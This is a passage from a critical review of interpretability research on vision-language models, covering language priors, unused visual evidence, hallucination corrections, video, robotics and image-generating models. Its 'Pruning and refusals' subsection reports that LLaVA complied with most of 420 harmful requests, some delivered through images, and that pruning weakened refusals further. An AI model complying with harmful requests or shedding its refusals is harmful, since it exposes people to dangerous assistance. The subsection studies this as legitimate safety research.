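If language priors cause errors, they should do so most clearly when a picture contradicts them. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* tested ten VLMs on 493 pictures of everyday objects in altered colours, such as a blue banana. It used the logit lens on the last token to compare the scores for the visible colour and the usual one at every layer. On average, the visible colour took a stable lead 36 to 71% of the way through the network, depending on the model. The paper counted a picture as a success if the visible colour led at the last layer, which happened in 58 to 96% of the pictures, depending on the model.

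It then compared how strongly the models had encoded the colour in successes and failures, using two measures:

- **Distance:** how far the hidden states for the altered picture were from those for the normal one, before the visible colour took the lead. The average distance in successes was 0.81 to 1.20 times that in failures. In six models the difference was not statistically significant, and in three of the other four the distance was larger in failures.
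- **Probes:** how well a linear classifier could read the visual attribute. A tenth of the way through the network, the probes already had an AUC between 0.865 and 1.000 in the seven smaller models. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) Their average confidence in successes and failures differed by at most about 0.02.

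Across those seven models, the success rate correlated at 0.198 with the distance and at 0.847 with the final gap between the scores for the two colours. The paper concludes that the models encode the colour and then fail in "arbitration", the choice between what is visible and what is usual.

The two correlations add little to this argument. A success is defined as a picture in which the final gap favours the visible colour, so models with larger average gaps will tend to have more successes. The distances aren't comparable between models because hidden states differ greatly in scale, and DeepSeek-Janus's distances were 47 times as large as LLaVA-NeXT's. Seven models are also too few to show that there is no correlation.

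The comparisons within each model are better evidence, but the failures may not all be wrong answers. In InternVL2 and LLaVA-NeXT, the visible colour ranked on average between 69th and 559th among the possible next tokens, so the model was probably often about to write some other word. These two models accounted for 348 of the 631 failures among the smaller models. In a different experiment later in the paper, InternVL2's accuracy on 293 of the pictures was 83.6%, far above its success rate of 58% here.

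The paper also acknowledges that probes trained on labels for particular attributes would be a more targeted test, since its own probes may have picked up features that accompany the change of colour. Still, the finding that the evidence was present is plausible here, partly because the colour of a whole banana is so easy to encode that it would be surprising if an encoder missed it.

### Does the patching show that the prior wins?

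To test for a causal effect, the paper patched hidden states from runs on normal pictures into runs on altered ones, using 100 pictures per model. It did this at the layer where the visible colour became the leading answer. Patching the states at every position changed 60 to 84% of answers from the visible colour to the usual one, while patching only the last token's state changed 0 to 1%.

The first result was bound to happen because once every hidden state at a layer comes from the yellow banana, the remaining layers compute the same next word as they did for the yellow banana. This would happen at any layer, so the result does not identify the layer where the model makes its choice. "Yellow" also correctly describes the picture the states came from, so the new answer may come from vision and not from a prior. For the same reason, it means little that no answer changed from the usual colour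 to the visible one.

Copying only the visual tokens is more informative. This had nearly the full effect in most models, which shows that the later layers were still using the colour information in those tokens. In Qwen2-VL-7B it changed 57% of answers, compared with 82% for copying all positions, so some of the information had probably moved to other positions by then. None of this explains why a model sometimes answers "yellow" for a blue banana. To explain that, researchers would need to start from the wrong answers and find which change to the hidden states corrects them.

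The failure of last-token patching also depends on the layer being patched. If later layers can still read "blue" from the visual tokens, replacing the last token's state at an earlier layer will have little effect.

### Heads that bring in prior knowledge

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* found that patching the last token in later layers does change answers. It studied the opposite error, in which the picture overrides the knowledge that the question asks for. With a picture of a normal strawberry, five models answered "What color is a strawberry usually?" correctly at least 91% of the time. With a blue strawberry, their accuracy fell to between 18% and 56%. When the question asked for the visible colour, they were right at least 86% of the time, even on altered pictures.

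By patching between the two questions, the paper picked out 2.5 to 4.8% of attention heads, most of them in the second half of the network. It then switched off those that promoted the answer the question called for. In pictures where the model had answered both questions correctly, this changed 68 to 96% of the answers about the usual colour to the visible one, but only 0.8 to 7.5% of the answers about the visible colour. The model therefore seems to need a few heads to use its prior knowledge of colours, but not to use visual information.

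Some of these heads direct the flow of information. In the Qwen and LLaVA-NeXT models, they gave the image a larger share of attention when the question was about the visible colour. In PaliGemma, their attention hardly changed, so the information they read must have changed instead. A few later heads add the colour word itself. The division also appeared with pictures of other oddities, such as a snowplough clearing sand. Switching off the heads changed 38 to 59% of the answers based on general knowledge and 4 to 14% of those based on the image, although each model had only 17 to 33 usable examples.

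The main figures may overstate the difference between the two kinds of answer, because the method looked for heads that respond to the question. When heads were instead selected by changing the picture, switching them off altered up to 41% of visual answers in one model.

These heads could plausibly cause a model to call a blue banana yellow, but the paper did not test this because it analysed only pictures where the model could answer both ways. It does show that the language prior doesn't always override the picture. In these models, conflicting pictures caused many more errors on questions about general knowledge than on questions about the picture.

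### Estimating the share of errors due to unused evidence

Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, tried to measure how often wrong answers about ordinary photographs come from missing evidence and how often from unused evidence. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B multiple-choice questions about the colour, material or shape of objects in some 6,000 photographs. For every wrong answer, they used probes to look for evidence of both the object and the correct attribute.

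The attribute probe, VELens, applies the logit lens to the visual tokens inside the object's outline. For a red traffic light, VELens checks at each layer what share of the other colour words rank below "red", and averages this share over the tokens. A small classifier then combines the layers' scores into a yes or no. For the object, a probe based on attention worked best. Together, the probes had an AUC of 0.95 on LLaVA and 0.91 on Qwen.

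The probes found both kinds of evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Probes make mistakes, however, so Veikherman and colleagues derived bounds on the true share. Call the true share of errors with encoded evidence μ, and the share in which the probe finds evidence p. The probe's misses come from both kinds of error:

1 − p = (miss rate with evidence) × μ + (miss rate without evidence) × (1 − μ)

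Neither miss rate on the right can be measured, because nobody knows which errors have evidence. The researchers therefore added noise to the object in each picture and measured how often the probe then found nothing. Call this rate m. They assume that the probe misses at least this often when the evidence is truly absent. Dropping the first term, which cannot be negative, gives

1 − p ≥ m (1 − μ), and so μ ≥ 1 − (1 − p)/m

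The upper bound works the same way. The researchers made the object stand out by blurring everything around it, and measured how often the probe then found evidence. Call this rate d. If the probe detects truly encoded evidence at least this often, then

p ≥ d μ, and so μ ≤ p/d

Suppose a probe finds evidence in 80% of errors. It finds evidence 95% of the time when the object is highlighted and misses it 90% of the time when the object is blurred. Unused evidence then accounts for at least 1 − 0.20/0.90 = 78% of errors and at most 0.80/0.95 = 84%.

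With the real data, the lower bounds were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. These imply that the probe missed the evidence in about 69% of the noisy pictures for LLaVA and 77% for Qwen. The upper bound is less useful. It is about 97% for LLaVA, because highlighting raised the detection rate only from 86.5% to 88.8%.

### How far the bounds can be trusted

The lower bound depends on the probe rarely finding evidence that isn't there. The researchers chose a noise level at which the object can still be identified and the correct answer stays the same. Some evidence of the attribute probably survives, which should make the bound more conservative. But noise is still a doubtful test, because it degrades the whole object and not just the attribute. In a real error, the model may have recognised a table but failed to encode its material. The visual tokens could still favour "wood" because tables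 are usually wooden, and the probe would count this as evidence. If noise makes the table harder for the model to recognise, it also weakens this clue, so the probe could seem more reliable than it is.

The effect could be large. If the probe detects evidence in 95% of the cases where it is present and in a fraction f of the cases where it is absent, then the true share of cases with evidence is μ = (p − f)/(0.95 − f), where p is the share in which the probe detects it. With p = 0.80, the true share is 82% if f is 10%, but only 57% if f is 60%. A better control would use pictures in which the object is clear and only the attribute is hidden, or in which the attribute is unusual for the object, like the blue banana.

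Some of the errors may also be disagreements about labels. The researchers merged detailed descriptions into a few categories, so octagonal and diamond-shaped objects count as "triangular" and beige ones as "white". A model that gives another answer is marked wrong. The probes were trained on the same labels, so they may find "evidence" for an answer that no sensible person looking at the picture would give.

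An intervention by Veikherman and colleagues gives some independent support for the probe's findings. They increased attention from the question's tokens to the object's visual tokens, which corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had found evidence and 12% of those in which it hadn't, while making just under 5% of correct answers wrong. The probe therefore tends to identify errors that are easier to correct. But about three quarters of the errors with apparent evidence remained, so either the model needed more than extra attention or the evidence was not there.

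The results also cover only three properties of objects whose location is known. A small patch of surface is often enough to identify colour and material, and encoders should capture such properties relatively well. Veikherman and colleagues point out that questions about relations, counting or general knowledge would need different probes. The 84.4% figure is an estimate for one model on one kind of question and probably does not apply to tasks that depend on fine detail.

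### What reinforcement learning changes

If models leave evidence unused, training should be able to improve their answers without improving the encoder. *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* tested this in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The model learned four tasks by reinforcement learning (RL), acting in simulated environments and receiving rewards for success. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake with holes in the ice and pushing boxes in the puzzle game Sokoban. At intervals, the researchers asked the model simple questions about pictures from these environments, such as how many holes a map contained.

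Accuracy on these questions rose by up to about 11 percentage points, but training on recorded expert play did not improve it. On the frozen lake, a probe on the encoder's output stayed between 66 and 69% accurate throughout. A probe on layer 17 of the 36-layer language model rose from 81% to a peak of 93%. Before training, the model answered only 29% of these questions correctly, so it was not using much of the information that the probes could read.

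Attention per visual token, relative to the average over all tokens, rose only from 0.340 to 0.358. To test whether attention matters, the researchers left the original model's weights unchanged and added a constant to its attention scores for visual tokens in the later layers. Accuracy rose by 5.0 points on the frozen lake and by 1.1 to 2.9 points in the other three environments. When they boosted attention to text instead, accuracy fell in three of the four. The gains are modest. If the test sets had 180 pictures for the card task and 140 for Sokoban, as the percentages suggest, the improvements there would amount to two and four more correct answers.

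The evidence that RL left perception unchanged is weaker than the title suggests. In Sokoban, the encoder probe was only 21 to 24% accurate, while the probe on layer 17 reached 48% even before training. The language model gets information about the picture only through the encoder, so the encoder probe must have missed much of that information. It could therefore have missed improvements too, and the paper acknowledges that the encoder's representations may have changed without affecting the probe. The paper also cites *RL Makes MLLMs See Better Than SFT* (2026), which found that direct preference optimisation, a related training method, can produce stronger and more localised visual representations than supervised training.

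### Which errors fit which explanation?

There is good support for unused evidence as the cause of errors in matching marked points, especially on things without names, and in simple counting. In both tasks, a readout of the hidden states was much more accurate than the model's answers, and the model had no strong prior that could have helped the readout guess. The black-dot experiment fits this pattern, since a probe read the number of dots much more reliably than Qwen2.5-VL-7B reported it. Unused evidence probably also explains many errors about colour, material and shape, but the share depends on how often the probe infers these properties from what is typical of the object.

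Missing evidence is more likely where the encoder itself does badly. CLIP alone correctly matched parts with the same use in only 29.5% of Fu and colleagues' questions, when guessing would give 25%. In InternVL, the full model could not make up for its encoder's poor performance on some tasks. Fu and colleagues also note that people consistently judge three-dimensional shape better than vision models do. Evidence can be both missing and unused in the same task. On low-level matching, even perfect use of CLIP's similarities would give the wrong answer 47% of the time, and the VLM did far worse.

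Unused evidence is easier to confirm than missing evidence. One successful readout, with suitable controls, can show that the evidence was present, but a failed one may only mean that the researchers used the wrong readout. This may partly explain why recent studies mostly report unused evidence.

Some errors don't fit either description. Venhoff and colleagues suggest that a model may encode a glacier's appearance and store which country the glacier is in, yet identify it too late to retrieve that fact. To answer whether a cat is to the left of a dog, a model must encode the relation between the animals as well as evidence of each one, and VELens cannot test for that relation.

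## Have the findings helped to correct models?

Back-patching raised accuracy on images by a few points, but most attempts to use such findings have targeted object hallucination, in which a model names things that are not in the picture. Hallucination of this kind is easy to measure because datasets such as COCO list the objects in each photograph. The usual measure for descriptions is CHAIR, which has two versions. CHAIR-S is the share of descriptions that mention at least one absent object, and CHAIR-I is the share of all mentioned objects that are absent. A model can lower CHAIR-S just by writing less, so the number of real objects it still mentions also matters. Another test, POPE, consists of yes/no questions such as "Is there a fork in the image?"

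### Subtracting an object that is not there

In *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024) used the logit lens to check a model's descriptions against its own visual tokens. They defined the model's internal confidence in an object o as

c(o) = the highest probability that the logit lens gives o, over all visual tokens and all layers

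If a description mentions a fork but no visual token ever decodes to "fork" with much probability, the fork is probably not in the image. On descriptions of 5,000 photographs, this test separated real from hallucinated objects better than the probability the model gave the word when writing it. Average precision was 22% higher for LLaVA-1.5 and 47% higher for InstructBLIP.

To remove an object, the researchers took the hidden state t of its name and edited each visual token h that pointed partly in the same direction:

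h′ = h − α (h · t / ‖t‖²) t

With α = 1, the edit removes the part of h that lies along t. For LLaVA the researchers used α = 3.5, which leaves a component 2.5 times as large as the original in the opposite direction. The edit therefore removes evidence for the object and also pushes the model away from it, much like the negative "knife" feature that Pach and colleagues used to steer LLaVA.

When the researchers used COCO's labels to pick the objects, subtracting an object's direction removed 86% of the hallucinated objects from LLaVA's descriptions but only 7% of the real ones. They infer that hallucinated objects are only weakly present in the visual tokens. But a model may also drop a doubtful object after almost any disturbance, and subtracting the direction of an unrelated object would show how often that happens. Subtracting the directions of all of a picture's hallucinated objects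 together eliminated 73% of them, yet CHAIR-I fell only from 14.6% to 11.2%, so the new descriptions probably contained new hallucinations.

The complete method detects hallucinated objects automatically, treating any object with an internal confidence below 0.1 as hallucinated. With this method, LLaVA's descriptions of 500 photographs contained 444 hallucinated objects. The count was 583 with beam search, the word-selection procedure that the method builds on, and 532 when the model chose the most probable word each time. With OPERA, which changes only how the model selects words, it was 462. The method therefore produced 24% fewer hallucinated objects than beam search but only 4% fewer than OPERA. Larger values of α made the descriptions nonsensical.

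### Too little attention, or attention to the wrong content?

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*, looked for signs of hallucination in attention. For each object word that LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote, they added up the attention to visual tokens in layers 5 to 18. Hallucinated objects had lower totals than real ones, and in the examples the researchers inspected, different heads attended to different things. The total detected hallucinations with an AUC of 0.74, somewhat better than internal confidence did.

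Their correction raises every head's attention score S for visual token i by the average size of that score across heads:

new S(i) = S(i) + α × average over heads of |S(i)|

The added amount is never negative, so attention shifts from the text to the image, especially where many heads have large scores. CHAIR-S fell from 53.0% to 25.0%, while an F1 score for the objects mentioned, which also penalises leaving out real ones, hardly changed (76.7 to 76.1). In another model, Shikra, the F1 score fell from 75.3 to 72.7.

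The gain does not confirm that hallucinations arise in layers 5 to 18. The same boost in layers 0 to 4 also lowered CHAIR-S, to 31.0%, while boosting layers after 18 had no effect. Small classifiers trained on the attention pattern did almost as well with layers 0 to 4 as with layers 5 to 18 (AUC about 0.90 for both). Agreement between heads may not matter much in LLaVA, because a cruder boost that strengthens each head separately lowered CHAIR-S to 26.6%. It did matter in Shikra, where CHAIR-S was 45.8% with the cruder boost and 23.8% with the averaged one.

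Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attention, Different Truths*, reported that real and hallucinated objects drew similar amounts of attention in layers 20 to 27 of the same model, but that the attended tokens contained different information. When the model wrote "suitcase" for a real suitcase, the logit lens decoded the most attended visual tokens as "suit" and "lug". When it hallucinated a cell phone, it attended to a blurry patch of ground that did not decode to anything like a phone.

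Wang and colleagues turned this into a detector that compares each object word with the words decoded from its three most attended visual tokens. The detector had an F1 score of 0.79, against 0.68 for both the attention total and internal confidence. They compared attention in later layers than Jiang, Chen and colleagues did, so both findings can be true. Wang and colleagues' conclusion that insufficient attention does not cause hallucination is therefore too strong.

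The researchers then hid the most attended patches and had the model describe the picture again. About two thirds of the hallucinated objects disappeared from the description. The researchers attribute these hallucinations to ambiguous regions, such as a round, ceramic-looking area mistaken for a bowl. In the other third, the model attended to other patches and still named the object, apparently because such objects are common in that kind of scene, like a microwave in a kitchen. Any change to a picture can alter its description, so hiding random patches would be a useful control.

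The correction hides the patches in the first case. In the second, it also adds the logit-lens scores of the most attended token to the model's word scores. CHAIR-S fell from 49.8% to 26.8%. On the AMBER benchmark, the share of descriptions with a hallucination fell from 32.0% to 14.7%, while the share of real objects mentioned stayed at 51%.

In *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow*, Liu, Choi and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence that it matters which visual tokens a correction affects. They measured how the attention each visual token receives is distributed across layers. Attention to tokens on relevant objects tends to peak in a few layers, while attention to irrelevant tokens is spread more evenly. Blocking the text from attending to tokens with evenly spread attention raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 85.4% to 88.7% on POPE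 and from 55.6% to 60.5% on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes. On RealWorldQA, blocking the same number of random tokens gave 55.7%, and blocking the tokens with peaked attention gave 53.2%.

### Removing what visual tokens share with text

Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Overwrites Vision*, blame hallucination on the alignment of images with text. In their account, training gives visual tokens a large component that reflects general statistics of language and obscures the picture. They computed the main directions of variation k₁, k₂ and so on among the vectors of caption words, along with the average m, and removed those directions from each visual token v:

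v′ = v − Σⱼ ((v − m) · kⱼ) kⱼ

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, CHAIR-S fell from 52.8% to 45.6% and POPE accuracy rose from 82.8% to 83.8%, but the share of real objects mentioned fell from 77.9% to 75.1%. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, CHAIR-S fell similarly, from 35.2% to 29.8%, and the share of real objects mentioned did not fall. Another method, SID, did slightly better on one AMBER score for LLaVA.

The improvement is better established than the explanation for it. After the researchers removed the directions, linear probes identified objects more accurately, and the logit lens decoded some patches as "doorway" instead of "a". But deleting directions cannot add information to a vector. The same improvement could occur if the directions were large and similar in all patches, as in the hub problem that Krojer and colleagues corrected by rescaling. The researchers varied how many directions they removed and at which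 layer. To show that the language content of these directions matters, they would also need to remove equally large directions unrelated to text.

### Building the correction into training

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, train visual tokens to be readable. Their extra loss rewards a model when the logit lens decodes patches inside a cat's bounding box as "cat", and penalises it when patches outside the box decode that way. They compared this with ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples:

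| Test | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | With logit-lens loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 86.2% | 90.0% | 92.4% |
| POPE, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.8% | 90.5% | 93.9% |
| POPE, Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained only to locate objects | 86.8% | 86.3% | 87.9% |
| General questions (VQAv2), LLaVA-1.5-7B | 78.8% | 78.9% | 79.0% |

Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for more than half of the improvement in the first two rows. These models were trained on about 160,000 POPE-type questions, so the third row is a better test of whether the benefit generalizes. The benefit in that row is about one point.

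The loss applies only to the last layer, and no later layer uses the visual tokens. Making those final states readable therefore cannot by itself change an answer. The benefit must come from changes that the loss causes in earlier layers, and it may be partly due to the bounding boxes, which give the model the locations of objects. Clearer logit-lens maps are also weak evidence of better understanding when a model has been trained to produce them.

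Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet raises its accuracy there but can lower it on unusual versions of the same objects, such as sketches. To address this, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, penalise CLIP for activating SAE features that the original model did not use for an image, so it mostly has to reweight existing ones. In one example, CLIP had called a pirate ship a schooner. After fine-tuning with this method, the "pirate ship" feature overtook the "schooner" feature.

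After fine-tuning with the SAE method, CLIP averaged 64.6% accuracy on four ImageNet variants made up of unusual images, compared with 59.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. Penalizing any change to CLIP's image vectors, without an SAE, gave 64.5%, and Morelli and colleagues themselves call the gain over such penalties marginal. Nearly all of the benefit on these variants therefore comes from limiting change, whether or not the limits follow interpretable features. The SAE method did better on photographs from wildlife cameras at new locations (an F1 score of 38.1 against 34.7), although its score varied by 1.6 between training runs.

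### What simpler methods achieve

Three of the studies report CHAIR-S scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B alongside those of methods that need little or no diagnosis of the model's internal states, including VCD and PAI. VCD, a form of contrastive decoding, favours words that become less likely when the image is distorted. PAI increases attention to the image and also contrasts the model's word scores with its scores when no image is given.

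| Method | Jiang, Chen and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Saini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 53.0% | 49.8% | 52.8% |
| VCD | 58.6% | 56.3% | 51.6% |
| OPERA | 45.6% | 42.9% | – |
| PAI | 24.2% | 29.8% | – |
| Attention boost in layers 5–18 | 25.0% | 32.1% | – |
| Decoding attended tokens | – | 26.8% | – |
| Removing text directions | – | – | 45.6% |

PAI achieves most of the reduction without checking whether any particular object is real. Its score differs by more than five points between two studies, and with 500 photographs each score has a standard error of about two points, so the order of the best three methods is uncertain. Contrastive decoding by itself did little. Wang and colleagues ran VCD with random word sampling, and it improved slightly on the 59.0% that random sampling scored alone.

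Shortening the descriptions lowers CHAIR-S about as much as the correction does. When Jiang, Chen and colleagues limited the unmodified model to 64 tokens, CHAIR-S was 23.8%, slightly below the 25.0% of their correction with a limit of 512 tokens. However, the short descriptions left out more real objects, and their F1 score was 74.7 instead of 76.1.

Enlarging the part of the picture that a question concerns is an easy way to get higher resolution. In the comparison by Liu, Choi and colleagues, this raised LLaVA's POPE accuracy to 87.2%, a gain more than half as large as that from blocking attention, but it helped much less on RealWorldQA (56.7%). The main comparisons in these papers do not include an even easier method, prompting the model to mention only what it can clearly see.

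### Pruning and refusals

Interpretability methods have also been used to study how compression affects safety. Pruning sets a model's least important weights to zero, and quantisation stores weights with fewer bits. Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, gave compressed versions of LLaVA-1.6-13B 420 harmful requests, some of them conveyed by the image. Claude Haiku 4.5 sorted the answers:

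| Version | Genuine refusal | Incoherent | Complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.0% | 0.0% | 61.0% |
| 30% of weights pruned | 31.7% | 3.8% | 64.4% |
| 50% of weights pruned | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.1% |
| Quantised to 4 bits | 33.9% | 1.9% | 64.2% |

The half-pruned model refused less often than the original even when it answered coherently (28% of such cases versus 39%), although it would look safer if judged by compliance alone.

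Elluru and colleagues then used activation patching between harmful and harmless versions of each request to find the components responsible for refusals. The adapter had the largest effect, followed by attention in layers 13 to 16. Yet pruning the 30 highest-ranked components left genuine refusals at 32.5%, about the same as pruning 30 random ones (32.6%). Pruning only the adapter left them at 35.8%. They conclude that refusal is spread over many components.

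The patching result may also be weak evidence that the adapter helps produce refusals. The adapter processes only the image, so replacing its output swaps a harmful picture for a harmless one. This removes the reason to refuse, whether or not the adapter is involved in refusing. In the 226 pairs that differ only in their text, patching cannot change anything because the image is the same.

No paper on these corrections describes using them in a product, and all the experiments used openly available models. Anthropic's researchers have changed features in the company's own models, but Tarng and colleagues did so for research and used pictures typed as text. It is therefore unclear whether any developer uses such tools on images in practice.

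## Do the findings hold beyond small open models?

Most of the experiments described so far used open adapter models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and many used LLaVA-1.5, which dates from 2023. The knockout figures from Salazar and colleagues, for example, come mainly from Qwen3-VL-4B. Across the experiments, the questions were short and usually had one-word answers, because patches and knockouts are easiest to score on a single token.

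The leading models of late 2026 write long chains of reasoning before they answer, zoom into parts of an image and work as agents over many steps. Their developers keep the weights private, so outsiders can't patch their hidden states.

A few results extend to larger open models. LatentLens could describe visual tokens in models with 32 and 34 billion parameters, Kaduri and colleagues found signs of the text-mediated route in a 76-billion-parameter model, and the colour-conflict tests included three larger models. The most detailed work, such as tracing features through Gemma-3-4B, has been limited to small models.

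### What a visual token stands for

In LLaVA-1.5, a visual token starts as the vector for one patch, and inside the language model it can attend only to earlier tokens. Other designs change both properties. In Gemma 3, all of a picture's visual tokens can attend to one another, so the token for a patch at the top can take in information from the bottom at every layer. Ablating an object's tokens at a middle layer may therefore leave copies of the information about that object in other tokens.

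Some adapters also merge patches. Qwen2-VL combines each two-by-two block of patches into one token, so a small object may share its token with its surroundings, and ablating that token removes both. In InternVL3.5, the same object appears in both the overview tokens and the detailed tile tokens, so ablating only one set leaves the object in the other.

When the number of tokens depends on the size of the image, the tokens of two pictures may not line up position by position. For this reason, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, gave both pictures in each pair the same resolution. Some models have no separate image encoder, so findings about CLIP's attention heads have no obvious counterpart in them. *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) studies models of this kind, which receive raw image patches directly.

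### Models that also generate images

*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) notes that some proprietary systems now generate images within the language model instead of calling a separate image generator. Open models that do the same may therefore be a better guide to those systems than LLaVA-1.5.

Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrow Gate*, compared two such models, Chameleon and Emu3, with four models built on a finished language model. Chameleon and Emu3 learned from images and text from the start. In all six, a special token marks the end of the image. The researchers stopped the text from attending either to this marker or to the image tokens before it:

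| Model | Task | Intact | Marker blocked | Image tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | Questions | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Chameleon-7B | Captions | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Emu3 | Questions | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Emu3 | Captions | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Questions | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Captions | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

Chameleon evidently collects much of the picture's content in the marker, and the text tokens then draw on it from there. Patching supports this: when the researchers replaced the marker's hidden state with one from a picture of a different animal, that animal became the more probable answer in about 90% of cases in Chameleon and 75% in Emu3. The same patch had no effect in LLaVA-OneVision. Emu3 is less clear, though, because its answers to questions worsened more when the image tokens were blocked.

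In Chameleon's middle and final layers, the last image token received 66 to 86% of the text's attention to the image, but its hidden state contained almost no information about the kind of animal shown, so attention weights alone would have pointed to the wrong token. *FusionAudit* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for words pasted onto pictures. Attention to the words more than doubled in models that fuse images and text deeply, yet these models gave the words as their answer less often.

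Serra and colleagues suggest three causes of the narrow gate: training to generate images, training on both images and text from scratch, and an image tokenizer that records local visual detail rather than meaning. Training to generate images can't be sufficient, because two of the other four models, Janus and VILA-U, also generate images and have no such gate. Chameleon and Emu3 share the other two properties, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The architecture doesn't require the gate, because after fine-tuning with the marker blocked, the model performed almost as well without the marker.

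Image and text vectors in Chameleon are nearly perpendicular at every layer, which might suggest that the model has separate concepts for each. Zeng and colleagues tested this in three other image-generating models, UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid. For each of eight concepts, they averaged the difference in hidden states across 100 pairs of sentences that differed in one respect, such as happy or sad, and did the same with pairs of images. They then added the text vector while the model generated images and the image vector while it generated text, and an AI judge compared the results with unsteered ones.

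In UniAR's middle layers, vectors from text affected images 84% as much as vectors from images did, and vectors from images affected text 74% as much as vectors from text did. Left and right were the exception, with almost no transfer between text and images either way. UniAR still keeps images and text apart, with its average happy image over ten times as far from its average happy sentence as from its average sad image. But the change from sad to happy points in a similar direction for both (cosine similarity 0.47).

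Similar directions can't fully explain why steering transfers, because it still transferred in Emu3.5, where the image and text vectors were nearly perpendicular for every concept except colour. The transfer scores for Emu3.5 and Liquid also look better than they should, because image vectors steered images only weakly in these models and were therefore easy for text vectors to match.

Image generation also makes possible a new kind of lens, in which a model generates an image from its own hidden state. Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro (2026) applied this to six models in *The Elephant in the Question*. They took the hidden state at "animal" in the question "On which continent does the biggest land animal live?", rescaled it, and inserted it in place of "thing" in the request "a photo of a thing". Models that had answered "Africa" without mentioning an elephant then generated an image of one.

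In five models, this worked for at least two thirds of the questions of this type that the model had answered correctly. The logit lens and two related tools ranked the unnamed object among their ten most likely words for at most four questions per model. A harder test used pairs of descriptions with the same last word, such as "trunk" for an elephant and for a tree. Both drawings were right in only 2 to 8 of 30 pairs, so some of the earlier successes may reflect what the last word suggests by itself.

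### Video

*CIRCUITPROBE* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) repeated several image experiments on video models with about 7 billion parameters, using questions that a model answered correctly from the video but not when the important object was hidden. In the video version of LLaVA-NeXT, ablating the object's tokens and their neighbours (634 tokens on average) left 7.4% of the open-ended answers correct, while ablating 900 random tokens left 89.3%. The logit lens decoded objects and actions mainly in the middle to late layers, as in image models.

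Objects were less localised in the video version of LLaVA-OneVision, where 51.7% of answers survived the same ablation. That model probably also holds information about the object in other tokens.

The order of events is harder to study. When Zhang and colleagues reversed the frames, LLaVA-OneVision kept about 54% of its correct answers and Qwen2.5-VL kept 79%. The researchers conclude that the models gather evidence frame by frame, with more weight on recent frames, and do not explicitly represent how one state leads to another. The reversal test is poor evidence for this because a model that followed the order correctly should also change some of its answers. For example, a reversed video of someone sitting down shows someone standing up.

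They then looked for attention heads that spread their attention over many frames, and amplified them in different ranges of layers. The best range raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on a test of temporal understanding from 73.6% to 76.0%. The paper reports gains in every model, but in the version of LLaVA-OneVision trained on images, amplifying heads anywhere from layer 15 onwards lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 1.0 points.

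### Robots

Models that control robots often add an action expert, a network that turns a VLM's hidden states into movements. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* patched the action experts of two such models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, at 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations. It altered the instruction and measured how much the predicted movement differed from the demonstrated one.

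An empty instruction strongly affected both models, and one that gave the opposite direction, such as "right" instead of "left", affected them even more. Naming an object not in the scene had much less effect, and in GR00T it mattered about as much as replacing the object's name with a synonym. The models may therefore rely on the camera to decide what to pick up. The paper cites Grant and colleagues, who found that visual activations alone could restore nearly the same behaviour in fine-tuned robot models without any instruction. However, the score always uses the original demonstration, so it can show that an instruction affects the movement but not that the robot follows it.

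The study also tested attribution patching, a gradient-based approximation that much of the work on circuits relies on. Its estimates correlated with the results of real patches at 0.95 in GR00T but only 0.09 in π0.5, where the estimates for reversed directions had the wrong sign. Nikankin and colleagues used a more careful version of the method and tested the resulting circuits by ablation, but studies without such a check could be ranking the wrong components.

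### Does a model look again while it reasons?

Methods designed for one-token answers don't transfer easily to long answers. If an intervention changes one early word, the model writes different text from then on, and its hidden states no longer correspond to those of the original run. Instead, researchers have mostly removed the image partway through and scored the final answer.

Early results suggested that models soon stop needing the image as they reason. In *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning* (2025), removing the image during reasoning lowered performance by only 2.2%. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) calls this fading attention to the image "visual forgetting" and reports that showing the image again at intervals partly helped. *From Narrow to Panoramic Vision* (2026) reports that models which attend more to visual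 tokens do better on visual reasoning tests, although this correlation across models could have other causes.

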